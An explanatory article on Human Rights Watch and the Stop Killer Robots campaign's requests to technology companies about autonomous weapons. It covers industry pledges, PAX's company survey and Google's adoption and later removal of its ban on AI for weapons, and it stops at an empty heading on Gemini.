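# Human Rights Watch and technology companies' positions on autonomous weapons

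## What Human Rights Watch and the campaign ask of technology companies

Human Rights Watch (HRW) is a non-governmental organisation based in New York that investigates human rights abuses and presses governments to end them. Since 2012 it has campaigned for an international treaty on autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", which find and attack targets without a person approving each attack. It mainly tries to persuade states, but private companies make much of the software these weapons need. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition HRW helped found, has asked those companies not to help develop these weapons and to publicly support the treaty.

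HRW had campaigned against other weapons before it took up autonomous ones. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, it helped to win a pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers in 1995, and it chairs the coalitions that pushed for the treaties against landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). In November 2012, in *Ban 'Killer Robots' Before It's Too Late*, the press release for the report *Losing Humanity*, HRW urged governments to pre-emptively ban weapons that could choose and fire on targets without human intervention. A month earlier it had gathered a dozen activists from a handful of other groups. Mary Wareham recalls in *Passing the Baton* that they agreed to set up the campaign, which launched publicly in April 2013. The campaign is now called Stop Killer Robots and has more than 300 member organisations.

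Wareham coordinated the campaign from 2012 until March 2021 while she was advocacy director of HRW's Arms Division, so outsiders could easily take the two bodies for one. When she wrote to Google in 2018, she signed for the campaign but gave HRW's Washington office as her address. In March 2021 she handed the campaign over to its own staff and stayed at HRW. According to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*, she is now deputy director of the Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division, which absorbed the old Arms Division. HRW still holds one of the twelve seats on the campaign's steering committee. An HRW employee therefore wrote the campaign's early letters to companies, but the campaign's statements since March 2021 come from a separate staff.

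### Which weapons the demand covers

*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, defines autonomous weapons systems as those that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human input. Once a person switches the weapon on, software searches data from cameras, radar or heat sensors for something that fits a target description. If the software finds a match, the weapon fires without anyone reviewing the choice. Selecting and engaging targets are the "critical functions", and the campaign wants people to keep control of both.

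Some weapons have worked roughly this way for years. Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun shoot down incoming missiles with considerable autonomy, but within narrow limits of target, place and time. The definition covers more weapons than campaigners want to ban, so they use another term, meaningful human control, to specify what they would allow. It means that a person must understand, decide on and be able to stop each use of force, with enough time and information to do so. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to UN talks that September, lists elements the organisation wants to keep in the draft text. They include a responsible chain of command, limits on the scale, area, duration and number of attacks, a rule that only a human may change the weapon's targets or mission, and a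 way to switch it off.

HRW wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, ban those that target people, and regulate the rest. Older campaign documents, including the letters to companies, use the term "fully autonomous weapons" for weapons without such control.

A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the formal decision to a person. The example of an armed drone filming a road can illustrate the boundaries between these types of systems.

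The campaign's demand does not cover software that only marks vehicles in drone video so that an analyst can find them faster. Google's software did this kind of work for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for sorting drone footage. The campaign still worried that software for identifying objects could quickly become software for identifying targets.

The same software could also rank the vehicles and propose one for attack, which an officer would then approve or reject. This is decision support, and it too formally falls outside the original demand because a person still selects the target, though that person may decide little in practice. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for diplomats, cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an Israeli system that nominated suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. Officers reportedly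 spent about 20 seconds on each name, in many cases checking only that the target was male. HRW and the campaign, which has widened its mandate since 2025, now ask states for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, alongside a treaty on autonomous weapons.

In the final case, the officer launches the drone towards the road with a target description, and the software picks a vehicle and fires. The campaign asked companies to refuse this. HRW's treaty might still permit a drone that could attack only warships, in a small patch of sea, for ten minutes, under an operator able to call it off, but it would forbid one whose target description fitted human beings, however tight the limits. Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions* says that there are no verified reports yet of weapons choosing and attacking targets without human approval, but that many states are deploying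 precursors to such weapons.

### The two requests and their limit

On 13 March 2018, Wareham wrote to the heads of Google and its parent company Alphabet, asking Google to declare as company policy that it would take no part in "work aimed at the development and acquisition" of fully autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, 2018). Wareham also invited the company to "publicly support the effort to conclude a legally binding instrument" prohibiting them. In *Google, other companies must endorse ban*, from the same spring, the campaign made both requests to Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle as well, and cited Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian firm that had already made such a pledge, as a model.

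A company's refusal limits only that company, which can change its mind. Supporting a treaty requires little of a company at first, but helps bring about a law that would bind its competitors too. In *The Power of a Question in Silicon Valley*, Marta Kosmyna, then the campaign's lead for the technology industry, called principles and self-regulation an admirable first step but said that legislation was still urgently needed.

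Kosmyna wrote that the campaign's members often questioned particular military projects, but "we do not ask or advocate for companies not to work with militaries". The campaign opposed autonomy in selecting and engaging targets and had no general objection to military or police uses of AI. More than four thousand Google employees went much further that year and wanted the company to promise never to build "warfare technology". A company could meet all the campaign's formal demands and still sell an army cloud storage, logistics software or image analysis for drones. This made the demands easier to accept, but they did not cover systems such as Lavender that can reduce a human decision to a formality.

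HRW's own publications on autonomous weapons mostly address governments. The recommendations in its 2025 report are all for states. *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) concerns a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, but HRW still directed its demand to the governments then meeting in Geneva.

### Why a campaign aimed at states goes to companies

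A company can adopt a policy on autonomous weapons without waiting for those governments to agree. They have discussed the weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a single country can block a decision. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept the November 2026 conference from opening treaty negotiations. The campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference instead gave its expert group two more years to draft a text and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

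Companies also hold the technology that autonomous weapons need, much of which is "dual-use". For example, the software that lets a delivery robot recognise a pedestrian can help a weapon recognise a person. An engineer may not know whether a product will end up in a robot or a weapon, so Kosmyna urged technology workers to look at its intended end use and at customers, partners and investors.

People who build software also lend the campaign credibility, because diplomats in Geneva have to judge claims about what software can and cannot do. Stop Killer Robots' *10 Ways for Tech Workers to Get Involved* notes that more than 25,000 AI experts had signed open letters since 2015, which the campaign values because it conveys urgency to policymakers. HRW has used industry opinion in the same way. Its 2022 contribution to CQ Researcher's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* names industry among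 the treaty's supporters and mentions a pledge by six robotics companies not to weaponise their robots.

The campaign also hopes to create stigma. Kosmyna argued that a treaty would stigmatize removing human control from weapons so strongly that even countries outside it would feel pressure to comply. Public refusals by well-known companies could start building that stigma before a treaty exists, though it is unclear how much a military power would care.

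The campaign's letter to Google quoted statements from within the company, including chief executive Sundar Pichai's remark that "countries need to demilitarize AI" and the Google laboratory DeepMind's statement to a British parliamentary committee in 2016 that it supported a treaty ban. Campaigners spoke at technology conferences and stencilled messages in chalk near the New York offices of Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir. Kosmyna encouraged audiences to ask executives about autonomous weapons in public to "get them on the record". Employees could do the same at company meetings, sign a personal pledge or write to their chief executive. The campaign offered those ready to become whistleblowers contacts with lawyers, journalists and workers who had taken a stand elsewhere.

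### The case for refusing, and the case against

The argument for refusal starts with the legal limits on using force. Soldiers must tell civilians from combatants and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Police officers may use lethal force only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort to protect life. In its 2025 report, Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would fail at these judgements because they could misread a tone of voice or a facial expression and could not talk a frightened person down. This is partly a forecast about engineering, and Human Rights Watch considers it unlikely, though not impossible, that machines will ever interpret people as well as people do. Progress in AI could weaken this premise more than the argument's other premises.

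Dignity is the premise that would still apply if autonomous weapons never made mistakes. In its submission to the UN secretary-general, Human Rights Watch (2024) quoted the late UN expert Christof Heyns, who argued that letting machines determine when to use force against humans "is to reduce those humans to objects". On this view, a weapon that matches a person to a data profile, without understanding what a life is worth, wrongs that person even when it hits a lawful target. Someone who judges weapons only by how many people they wrongly kill will not accept this, and much of the wider disagreement is about this point.

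HRW adds that there may be no one to hold accountable for the result. Prosecutors would struggle to convict an operator for an act the operator could not have foreseen, and victims would find it hard to sue the programmers. The report also warns that biased training data could lead to discrimination, that such systems could discourage peaceful protest, and that developers would probably need mass surveillance to train and test them.

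The same argument applies to companies. A company that supplies targeting software helps make the weapon possible, and no treaty yet forbids the weapon, so the company has to set the limit itself.

The usual reply to these requests is that someone else will build the weapons anyway. Kosmyna answered that companies and workers must commit themselves because technology was advancing faster than regulation, but this repeats the demand without addressing the objection. The request for a treaty is a better answer, since a common rule would take away a rival's advantage, but the United States and Russia oppose such a treaty, and none exists. A company can still decline to build the weapons on the grounds that it is responsible for its own part in building them, even though declining may not reduce their number.

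Supporters of autonomy also say that such weapons could be more precise and so save lives. Kosmyna replied that they would behave unpredictably and might hit friendly troops, and that armies can gain precision without giving up human control. A guided missile, for example, can accurately strike a target that a person chose. Bonnie Docherty, lead author of the 2025 report, grants in the International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that soldiers and police officers "often egregiously violate human rights". But she thinks it would be worse to replace them with machines that cannot understand the consequences of what they do. If autonomous weapons turned out to kill fewer civilians, her argument would have to rest on dignity and accountability alone.

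Governments that resist a treaty have a legal argument that is stronger than their argument about precision. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, sets out the American position that the laws of war already apply in full to these weapons and that people cannot hand their responsibility for compliance to a machine. On this view, those laws do not require a fixed formula such as "meaningful human control" at every stage of a weapon's life, and adding one could rule out legitimate capabilities. For example, a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a rule that a person must approve each shot could get them killed. If existing law is enough, a company also has less reason to refuse a customer who obeys it.

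HRW's proposal partly addresses the missile-defence case, since it would regulate such systems rather than ban them. Whether rules written for human soldiers can govern software at all is a harder question. Jurist reported that most governments at the November 2026 conference thought they could not, because the people who wrote the existing laws did not have automated targeting in mind.

Technology companies worry that a ban would hold back AI research. Kosmyna pointed out that biologists do not complain about the Biological Weapons Convention, nor chemists about the ban on chemical weapons. She wanted technical experts to help draft the treaty, and added that a war crime involving an autonomous weapon could turn the public against AI in general. The comparison with chemistry is fair as long as a treaty restricts a use of AI, as the campaign proposes, but it would not hold for export controls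 or inspections of dual-use software.

### A broader ground: the UN Guiding Principles

HRW's second basis for making demands of companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which apply however an autonomous weapon is defined. Under the principles, companies should avoid causing or contributing to abuses and should address those linked to their business. Privacy International, which also sits on the campaign's steering committee, stresses that the principles apply to technology companies like any others. The principles call for "due diligence", which includes checking whether a company's safeguards work and telling the people affected what it has done.

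HRW invoked the Principles in its own name in February 2025, after Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons. It wrote in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) that all companies must respect human rights "across their products and services". In its June 2026 briefing, HRW applied this to firms with military or classified contracts, and added that they have a duty to make more thorough checks where there is armed conflict, because the risk of grave abuses is higher.

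Due diligence under the Principles also covers the drones that the campaign's original demand leaves out. A company whose software only marks vehicles in a video, or only proposes one for attack, would have to ask what the army does with the output, how long officers take to check it and what happens when it is wrong. But due diligence is a less precise standard than a promise not to build fully autonomous weapons. An outsider can hold a company to that promise, whereas two companies could each carry out due diligence on the same contract and reach opposite conclusions. Courts also cannot enforce the Principles directly. *When algorithms go to war* (2026), by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation in the campaign, gives states the primary responsibility for making and enforcing the rules, and says that companies and their investors must make sure their products do not contribute to violations.

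## Pledges by robotics and AI companies not to build autonomous weapons

No court enforces a company's public pledge not to build or sell a weapon. The value of such a pledge depends on what it forbids and permits, whether the company also backs a treaty, and whether anyone checks compliance. Between 2014 and 2022, people in the robotics and AI industries signed five prominent texts on autonomous weapons, two of which contain no promise about the signatories' own products.

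| Text | What signatories promised not to do | What they could still do | What they asked of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearpath Robotics, August 2014 | Build weapons that can take lethal action without a human making the final decision | Sell autonomous robots to armed forces, including for reconnaissance | An international ban |
| Founders' letter, August 2017 | No promise | No limit | Protection from autonomous weapons, through the CCW |
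| UK letter, April 2018 | No promise | No limit | British support for an international duty to keep meaningful human control |
| Future of Life Institute pledge, July 2018 | Help develop, make, trade or use weapons that kill people without a human decision | Work on human-controlled drones and on defences against other weapons | International norms, regulations and laws |
| Six robot makers, October 2022 | Arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so | Arm other kinds of robot, and sell unarmed ones to armies and police | Rules against misuse of such robots |

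None of the five set up an outside check.

### Clearpath's pledge

Clearpath Robotics, of Kitchener, Canada, makes self-driving vehicles for land and water. Its founders first wanted to build a robot that clears minefields. By 2014 the company had 56 employees, and its clients included the Canadian and US defence departments. According to Robohub's *Clearpath’s public stance on Killer Robots sets precedence in corporate responsibility* (2014), the staff spent a Friday afternoon just before Christmas 2013 debating autonomous weapons. The company then polled them, and co-founder and chief technical officer Ryan Gariepy drafted an open letter, which Clearpath issued on 13 August 2014.

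Gariepy defined killer robots as "systems where a human does not make the final decision" before a machine takes potentially lethal action. Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) includes the full text. The definition is easy to apply, but it requires less than meaningful human control. An officer who glances at a machine's proposal and approves it has made the final decision, so Clearpath could have worked on such a system without breaking its pledge. The company also said it would keep supplying armed forces with autonomous systems, especially for logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue.

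In the letter, Gariepy granted that a computer might make fewer rash decisions under fire than a frightened soldier, but he thought the drawbacks were far greater. A robot would not refuse an inhumane order, and he did not expect computers to be able to judge in the foreseeable future whether a target was legitimate or an attack proportionate. He also believed that people who owned such weapons would come to value human life less. Civilian robotics did not need these weapons, he argued, since self-driving cars could be developed without them.

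Gariepy gave a more technical reason at a UN meeting in Geneva the next year (The New Atlantis, 2015). Robot designers trade flexibility against predictability, and he expected that military needs would push them towards flexibility. He pointed out that image-recognition software could identify a picture correctly, then fail to identify it after a change too small for a person to notice.

When the magazine's correspondent pressed him on where he drew the line, Gariepy, the pledge's author, said he would not work on the navigation of an autonomous tank, even if somebody else built the fire controls. But he had no answer about a drone that patrols an estate with a taser, or an algorithm that steers a missile away from people. "I don't want to think about all that," he said. "I have a business to run." He saw it as an advantage of private business that he could decide such cases as they came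 up, or change his mind. But he also wanted a law to settle them for him, so he did not think the pledge could replace a treaty.

The campaign believed Clearpath was the first company to make such a declaration and urged others to follow. Mines Action Canada, a co-founder of the campaign, said the firm had "set the ethical standard for robotics companies around the world". Clearpath later became a member of the campaign.

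Gariepy had written that Clearpath had more to lose than most by speaking out, but he told The New Atlantis that the declaration had helped him recruit top engineers who wanted to work with a clear conscience. The correspondent doubted that the company had lost anything on balance. Gariepy was more cautious in *Getting to Know Ryan Gariepy*, an interview with Morley, where he said that a surprising number of applicants had shown an interest in the issue but that he still expected to lose some military contracts eventually. All of this is one founder's impression, without figures. Clearpath grew to about 100 employees within roughly a year of the letter, but a young robotics firm might have done that anyway.

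In a talk that Communitech reported, Gariepy described seeing pictures of a Clearpath robot fitted with automatic weapons. The company had sold it to a university, which he believed had lent it to a private firm. "We had no control over this," he said. He still thought the pledge deterred some military buyers, who knew that Clearpath would refuse them follow-up contracts and technical support if they built autonomous weapons. That is plausible for customers who want a long relationship with the company, but the threat would have little effect on those who need only the hardware.

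Rockwell Automation, a large American maker of factory equipment, completed its purchase of Clearpath in October 2023 (Rockwell Automation, 2023). Gariepy stayed on and is Rockwell's vice president for robotics, according to Control Global's *Rockwell Automation stakes its claim in the future of robotics*. Rockwell does not appear to have confirmed or withdrawn the 2014 pledge, so it is unclear whether the pledge still stands. In 2014, Robohub suggested that Clearpath was able to take its stance partly because it was small and had no public shareholders. Rockwell is a listed company, and Gariepy now answers to its management.

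### Two letters that asked governments to act

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries signed an open letter to the United Nations. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who had released a similar letter from researchers in 2015, organised it. Gariepy signed first, and the others included Elon Musk of Tesla and two founders of DeepMind. They warned that autonomous weapons could become "the third revolution in warfare" (Conn, 2017) and implored the CCW's member states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". Clearpath Robotics (2017) presented this as a call for an international ban. The founders promised nothing about their own products, however, so a signatory's company could still take a contract for targeting software without breaking any commitment.

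The letter was more useful as pressure on governments. Walsh released it on the day UN talks on the weapons had been due to open. The organisers had postponed the talks because a few countries had not paid their dues. Human Rights Watch's *Private Sector Demands Action on Killer Robots* (2017) cited the founders' alarm as a reason for states to pass national bans and start negotiating a treaty in 2018, in another forum if the CCW remained stalled. It did not ask the founders to follow their letter with pledges by their companies.

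The British letter of 9 April 2018 was smaller, with twelve signatories. They included directors of small technology firms, such as the Shadow Robot Company and React AI, alongside academics and campaigners. One signatory ran Article 36, a British group that helped found the campaign. They wrote to Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, as talks opened in Geneva. Britain had already said it did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons, and the signatories wanted it to work for an international obligation to keep meaningful human control.

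Article 36's *Tech companies and civil society urge UK to take action* (2018) reproduces their argument. They wrote that if a society lets algorithms select targets without such control, it becomes hard to say in principle what else algorithms should not do. They added that the obligation would not limit innovation or amount to "a blanket exclusion" of AI from military work. Of the five texts, this is the closest to the campaign's position, perhaps because campaigners also signed it. It also carried the least commercial weight, since no large technology company took part.

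### The Future of Life Institute's pledge

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank separate from HRW that works on the risks of powerful technologies, released a pledge whose signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) reports signatures from more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals. Clearpath and Google DeepMind were among the signatories.

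The institute's president, Max Tegmark, welcomed the pledge as a shift "from talk to action". Conn called it the first concrete action by AI leaders, though Clearpath had made its own promise four years earlier. The pledge's terms "support" and "trade" cover more than the firm that assembles a weapon. But the institute defined lethal autonomous weapons as those that identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. This excluded drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. HRW's treaty would at least regulate such defensive systems. Neither the institute's definition nor Clearpath's specifies how much time or information the human needs.

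The number of signatures is also a poor measure of what the pledge prevented, because some signatories, such as University College London and the XPRIZE Foundation, were unlikely to manufacture arms. Companies with military customers and technology suited to targeting would have given up the most by signing. The signatories did call on governments to create "strong international norms, regulations and laws", which would apply to companies that had not signed.

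### The robot makers' promise of 2022

By 2022 people were attaching guns to robots that anyone could buy. Robert Playter, chief executive of Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, told Axios that he was worried about such "makeshift efforts by individuals" (*Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*, 2022). In October that year his company and five others (Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath, Open Robotics and the Chinese firm Unitree) promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to support others in doing so.

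This promise applies whether a person or the robot fires the weapon. A robot dog with a rifle that a soldier fires by remote control would break it, but would be allowed under Clearpath's 2014 letter. The signatories also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that would make the robots harder to arm. But the full text, in ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, adds that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use for defence and law enforcement. They asked policymakers to prohibit misuse of the robots and did not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons.

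Stop Killer Robots welcomed the letter but objected to its scope. Catherine Connolly pointed out in the campaign's *Robotics industry takes a stand* that the companies could still work with armies or police forces on other kinds of robots. Boston Dynamics' pledge also did not bind the rest of Hyundai, the South Korean group that owns it. Another subsidiary, Hyundai Rotem, was developing a walking robot that would carry weapons and had based a different military robot on Spot.

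Unitree has tested the pledge more than any other signatory. Its robot dogs, which start at about $1,600, had appeared with weapons even before it signed. When Russian media showed one carrying a rocket launcher, the company told the South China Morning Post that its products were for civilian use only and that it could not trace the sale. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with Unitree's name on its side and a rifle on its back taking part in joint exercises with Cambodia. The company denied selling to the Chinese military, according to AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon*.

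Kharon, a firm that researches business risks, described a Chinese military video from April 2025 in which a Unitree Go2 fires an automatic rifle, and a college's training exercise that July in which one robot carried a rifle and another a rocket launcher. American marines had armed and tested a Unitree robot in November 2023. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* that an armed version of a newer model had appeared at joint drills in Mongolia. Martina (2026) reported in *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* that state television had shown an armed Unitree robot with Chinese troops.

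These reports show that soldiers have armed Unitree's robots, but not that the robots chose their own targets or that Unitree fitted the weapons. In August 2025, the company said that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications, ThreatBeat reported. If so, Unitree may have kept its promise not to arm the robots itself.

Unitree's promise to review customers looks weaker. In procurement records, Kharon found at least eight university customers with licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after the pledge, that it was buying Unitree products for "weapon science and technology". It is not known whether Unitree saw those documents, and Chinese rules introduced in 2025 might prevent it from disclosing what it knows about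 military use. In June 2026, the Pentagon added Unitree to a list of companies that it says support China's military (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*). The listing is a rival government's judgement and did not test whether Unitree had complied with the 2022 letter.

### PAX's survey and the campaign's use of it

Pledges cover only the companies that choose to sign them. In 2019 PAX, the Dutch member of the campaign, also sought answers from companies that had not signed. For its report *Don't be evil?* it sent questions to 50 companies in 12 countries that worked on relevant technology, such as pattern recognition, drone swarms or ground robots. It graded each company on whether its technology could matter for lethal autonomous weapons, whether it worked on relevant military projects, and whether it had committed not to contribute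 to such weapons. PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots* reports that 7 companies showed "best practice", 22 were of "medium concern" and 21 were of "high concern". Google was rated "best practice", while Amazon and Microsoft were rated "high concern".

PAX's *Don't be evil?* ranks companies on their public statements, policies and known military contracts. PAX had no access to the companies' code or classified contracts. The ranking could show which companies had set a public limit, and outsiders could later quote those limits to them. PAX could not tell from this evidence whether a company kept to its limit, or whether a company without one was building anything objectionable.

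Whether a company answered PAX heavily affected how PAX classified it. Klare (2019) explained in *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* that a company with military work could be placed in the middle group if it told PAX that the work did not involve lethal autonomous weapons. A similar company that declined to answer could be placed in the bottom group. PAX's lead author, Frank Slijper, asked why Microsoft and Amazon were not denying that they developed such weapons. The question was fair, but the lack of a denial is weak evidence of a weapons programme.

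Favorable ratings could also become outdated quickly. PAX praised SoftBank, the Japanese group that then owned Boston Dynamics, for saying that it had no intention of developing technology with military uses. That assurance no longer covered Boston Dynamics after Hyundai bought the company. Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons in 2025.

PAX recommended that companies commit publicly and then write the commitment into a policy. According to PAX's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector*, the policy should include an ethics committee that assesses every project, a review of the possible uses of all the company's technology, and a contract clause forbidding customers to use it in lethal autonomous weapons. PAX also recommended that staff know what they are working on and be free to discuss their concerns. VisionLabs, a Russian company, told PAX that its contracts already prohibited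 military use and that it monitored what its partners built.

The contract clause would add the most to a pledge, because it gives the seller a legal claim against a buyer who breaks the clause. It would have suited Clearpath's sale to the university. But the company would still have had to find out about the loan, and the private firm that borrowed the robot would not have signed the contract.

One weekend that October, the campaign followed up the survey by bringing its own robot to the New York offices of Microsoft, Amazon, Clarifai and Palantir, with the message "Don't build fully autonomous weapons" and a request to support a ban. Clarifai, an image-recognition company, had worked on Project Maven. Liz O'Sullivan, who had resigned from the company over that work, joined the campaign's appeal for new international law.

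Stop Killer Robots' *Inaction by states allows tech companies and a handful of governments* (2019) listed the four companies and Anduril, a weapons maker, among those "at highest risk of endangering the world" by developing killer robots. This claim went further than PAX's evidence, which showed that companies had relevant technology and no clear commitment. The campaign mainly urged governments to open treaty negotiations.

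## Google's ban on AI for weapons and its removal

In June 2018, in response to a dispute over Project Maven, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons. Google's software for Maven did not choose targets, so the campaign objected mainly to what the work might lead to. Google deleted the promise in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

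### Project Maven and the campaign's letter

Maven began in 2017. American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and the Pentagon wanted software to pick out objects that analysts should look at. Google contributed tools from TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to recognise objects in unclassified footage. A spokesperson told the news site Gizmodo that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only".

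Stop Killer Robots (2018) warned Sergey Brin, then Alphabet's president, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that identifying objects "could quickly blur" into identifying targets for lethal force. The Pentagon's plans gave some grounds for this concern, since Maven's second phase, due that year, was meant to turn drone video into "actionable intelligence and decision-quality insights at speed".

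Mary Wareham's letter is dated 13 March 2018, though a campaign page from that spring gives 12 March and a 2025 campaign statement wrongly places the letter in 2019. She made the campaign's two requests and also asked Google to explain its part in Maven and the "policies and safeguards" it had told Gizmodo it was developing.

Besides Pichai's remark about demilitarizing AI, she quoted others at Google and Alphabet, including Eric Schmidt, Alphabet's former executive chairman. Asked about a ban on fully autonomous weapons at the Munich Security Conference in February, Schmidt said the technologies had "serious errors in them and should not be used in life decisions". DeepMind had gone furthest, since it also recommended in its 2016 evidence to Parliament that the British government back a treaty ban. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and 21 colleagues had signed the researchers' 2015 open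 letter calling for a ban.

Most of these statements committed Google to little. Pichai was talking about countries. Schmidt had stepped down in December 2017 and still chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. He objected to errors that engineers might one day fix. Only DeepMind had endorsed a treaty, and it did not speak for its parent company. Still, Google could hardly call the campaign's treaty request unreasonable when DeepMind had made the same recommendation two years earlier.

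Google replied to Wareham in April. According to Stop Killer Robots, the company said that the object-recognition software was "available to any Google Cloud customer", that the models used only unclassified data, and that the aim was to save lives and spare people tedious work. But an analyst who uses the software to confirm a vehicle can pass its position to an officer who orders a strike. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes Maven's video analysis as part of "targeting workflows". A company that offers the same tool to every customer, as Google said it did, also has little say over what each one does with it.

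### The petition and the 2018 principles

That month more than 4,000 employees signed the open letter against building "warfare technology". Dozens resigned in May, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). On 14 May more than 800 academics published a statement in solidarity with the employees. They wanted Google to support a treaty on autonomous weapons, as the campaign did, and to keep the personal data it collects out of military work. On 1 June Gizmodo reported that Google would leave Maven when its contract expired in 2019.

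On 7 June Google published its AI principles, which listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to injure them. Google also ruled out surveillance that violates international norms and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. It allowed exceptions for technology likely to cause overall harm if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, but made no such exception for weapons. It said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

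The campaign had asked Google to stay out of fully autonomous weapons. The weapons clause went further by also ruling out AI for weapons that a soldier aims and fires, such as some missiles. But the principles did not endorse a treaty, and they placed no limit on Google's competitors.

The words "principal purpose" were also open to interpretation. Google could have argued that the principal purpose of Maven's software was to sort video, so the clause would have permitted the contract that prompted Google to write it. A critic could have answered that the software would "directly facilitate" injury once officers used it to find targets. Google named no outside body to settle such questions. It called the principles "concrete standards", but also announced "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

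The campaign can claim some credit for the change. Its letter reached Google before the employees' petition, Google kept in contact with Wareham, and staff forwarded the principles to her and thanked her for her input. In 2025 the campaign recalled that it had "allied with" workers who helped end Project Maven, but only Google's part in the project ended. The data company Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

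The employees probably mattered much more than the campaign, because Google needed their labour. The principles also suggest this. A ban on AI for weapons in general was closer to the employees' demand than to the campaign's, and Google left out the treaty, which was one of the campaign's two requests. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract in 2018 after staff protests. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from DeepMind that year, reproduces the passage in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026).

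Turner writes that the principles also led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract later in 2018.

### What Google deleted in 2025

Google announced the revision on 4 February 2025 in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Google's *Responsible AI* replaced the 2018 principles with three broad tenets, on bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration, and dropped the list of applications the company would not pursue. Google still promised to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". It also promised to assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks, a test that now applied to weapons too.

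Google gave several reasons for removing the ban. It said AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology as widespread as mobile phones, and that bodies such as the G7 had published common standards for it. Google also thought democracies should win the global competition for AI leadership, and wanted companies and governments to work together to build AI that "supports national security".

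The first two reasons do little to explain the deletion. A company can sell a widespread technology and still decline to put it into weapons, and Google did not point to any common standard that limits weapons work. The argument about competition is stronger. If authoritarian governments are arming themselves with AI, refusing to supply democratic ones puts the democratic ones at a disadvantage, and the 2018 clause excluded even weapons under close human control. But Google could have met this concern by narrowing the clause to weapons without meaningful human control, which is roughly what the campaign had originally asked for. That would have let it work on weapons such as guided missiles that a person aims.

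Human Rights Watch took the reversal as evidence that "voluntary guidelines are not a substitute for regulation and enforceable law". It said it was unclear how far Google had followed the old principles, but that workers had at least been able to cite them when they objected to a project. It also complained that Google now promised to "align with" human rights without explaining how, and it expected a "race to the bottom".

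In a separate response, the Stop Killer Robots campaign accused Alphabet of reneging on its pledge and called on political leaders to regulate AI in weapons. It noted that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had withdrawn similar restrictions in 2024, and warned that more systems like Lavender could follow. It also offered to support technology workers who wanted to resist the change, an offer absent from HRW's response. Neither organisation asked Google to restore the clause.

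The revision was an especially large change for DeepMind. According to Turner, Google bought the laboratory in 2014 on an explicit promise that nobody would use its AI for military purposes. DeepMind and Hassabis signed the Future of Life Institute's pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in 2018. Hassabis later told staff that "nothing's changed about our principles", and Turner replied on an internal channel that Hassabis himself had removed the prohibitions.

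Hassabis defended the change by saying that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. His defence is compatible with DeepMind's 2016 evidence, since someone can want a treaty that binds every country and still refuse to hold back until one exists. It is harder to reconcile with the 2018 pledge, whose signatories promised to limit their own conduct whether or not a treaty existed.

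### Gemini on classified networks

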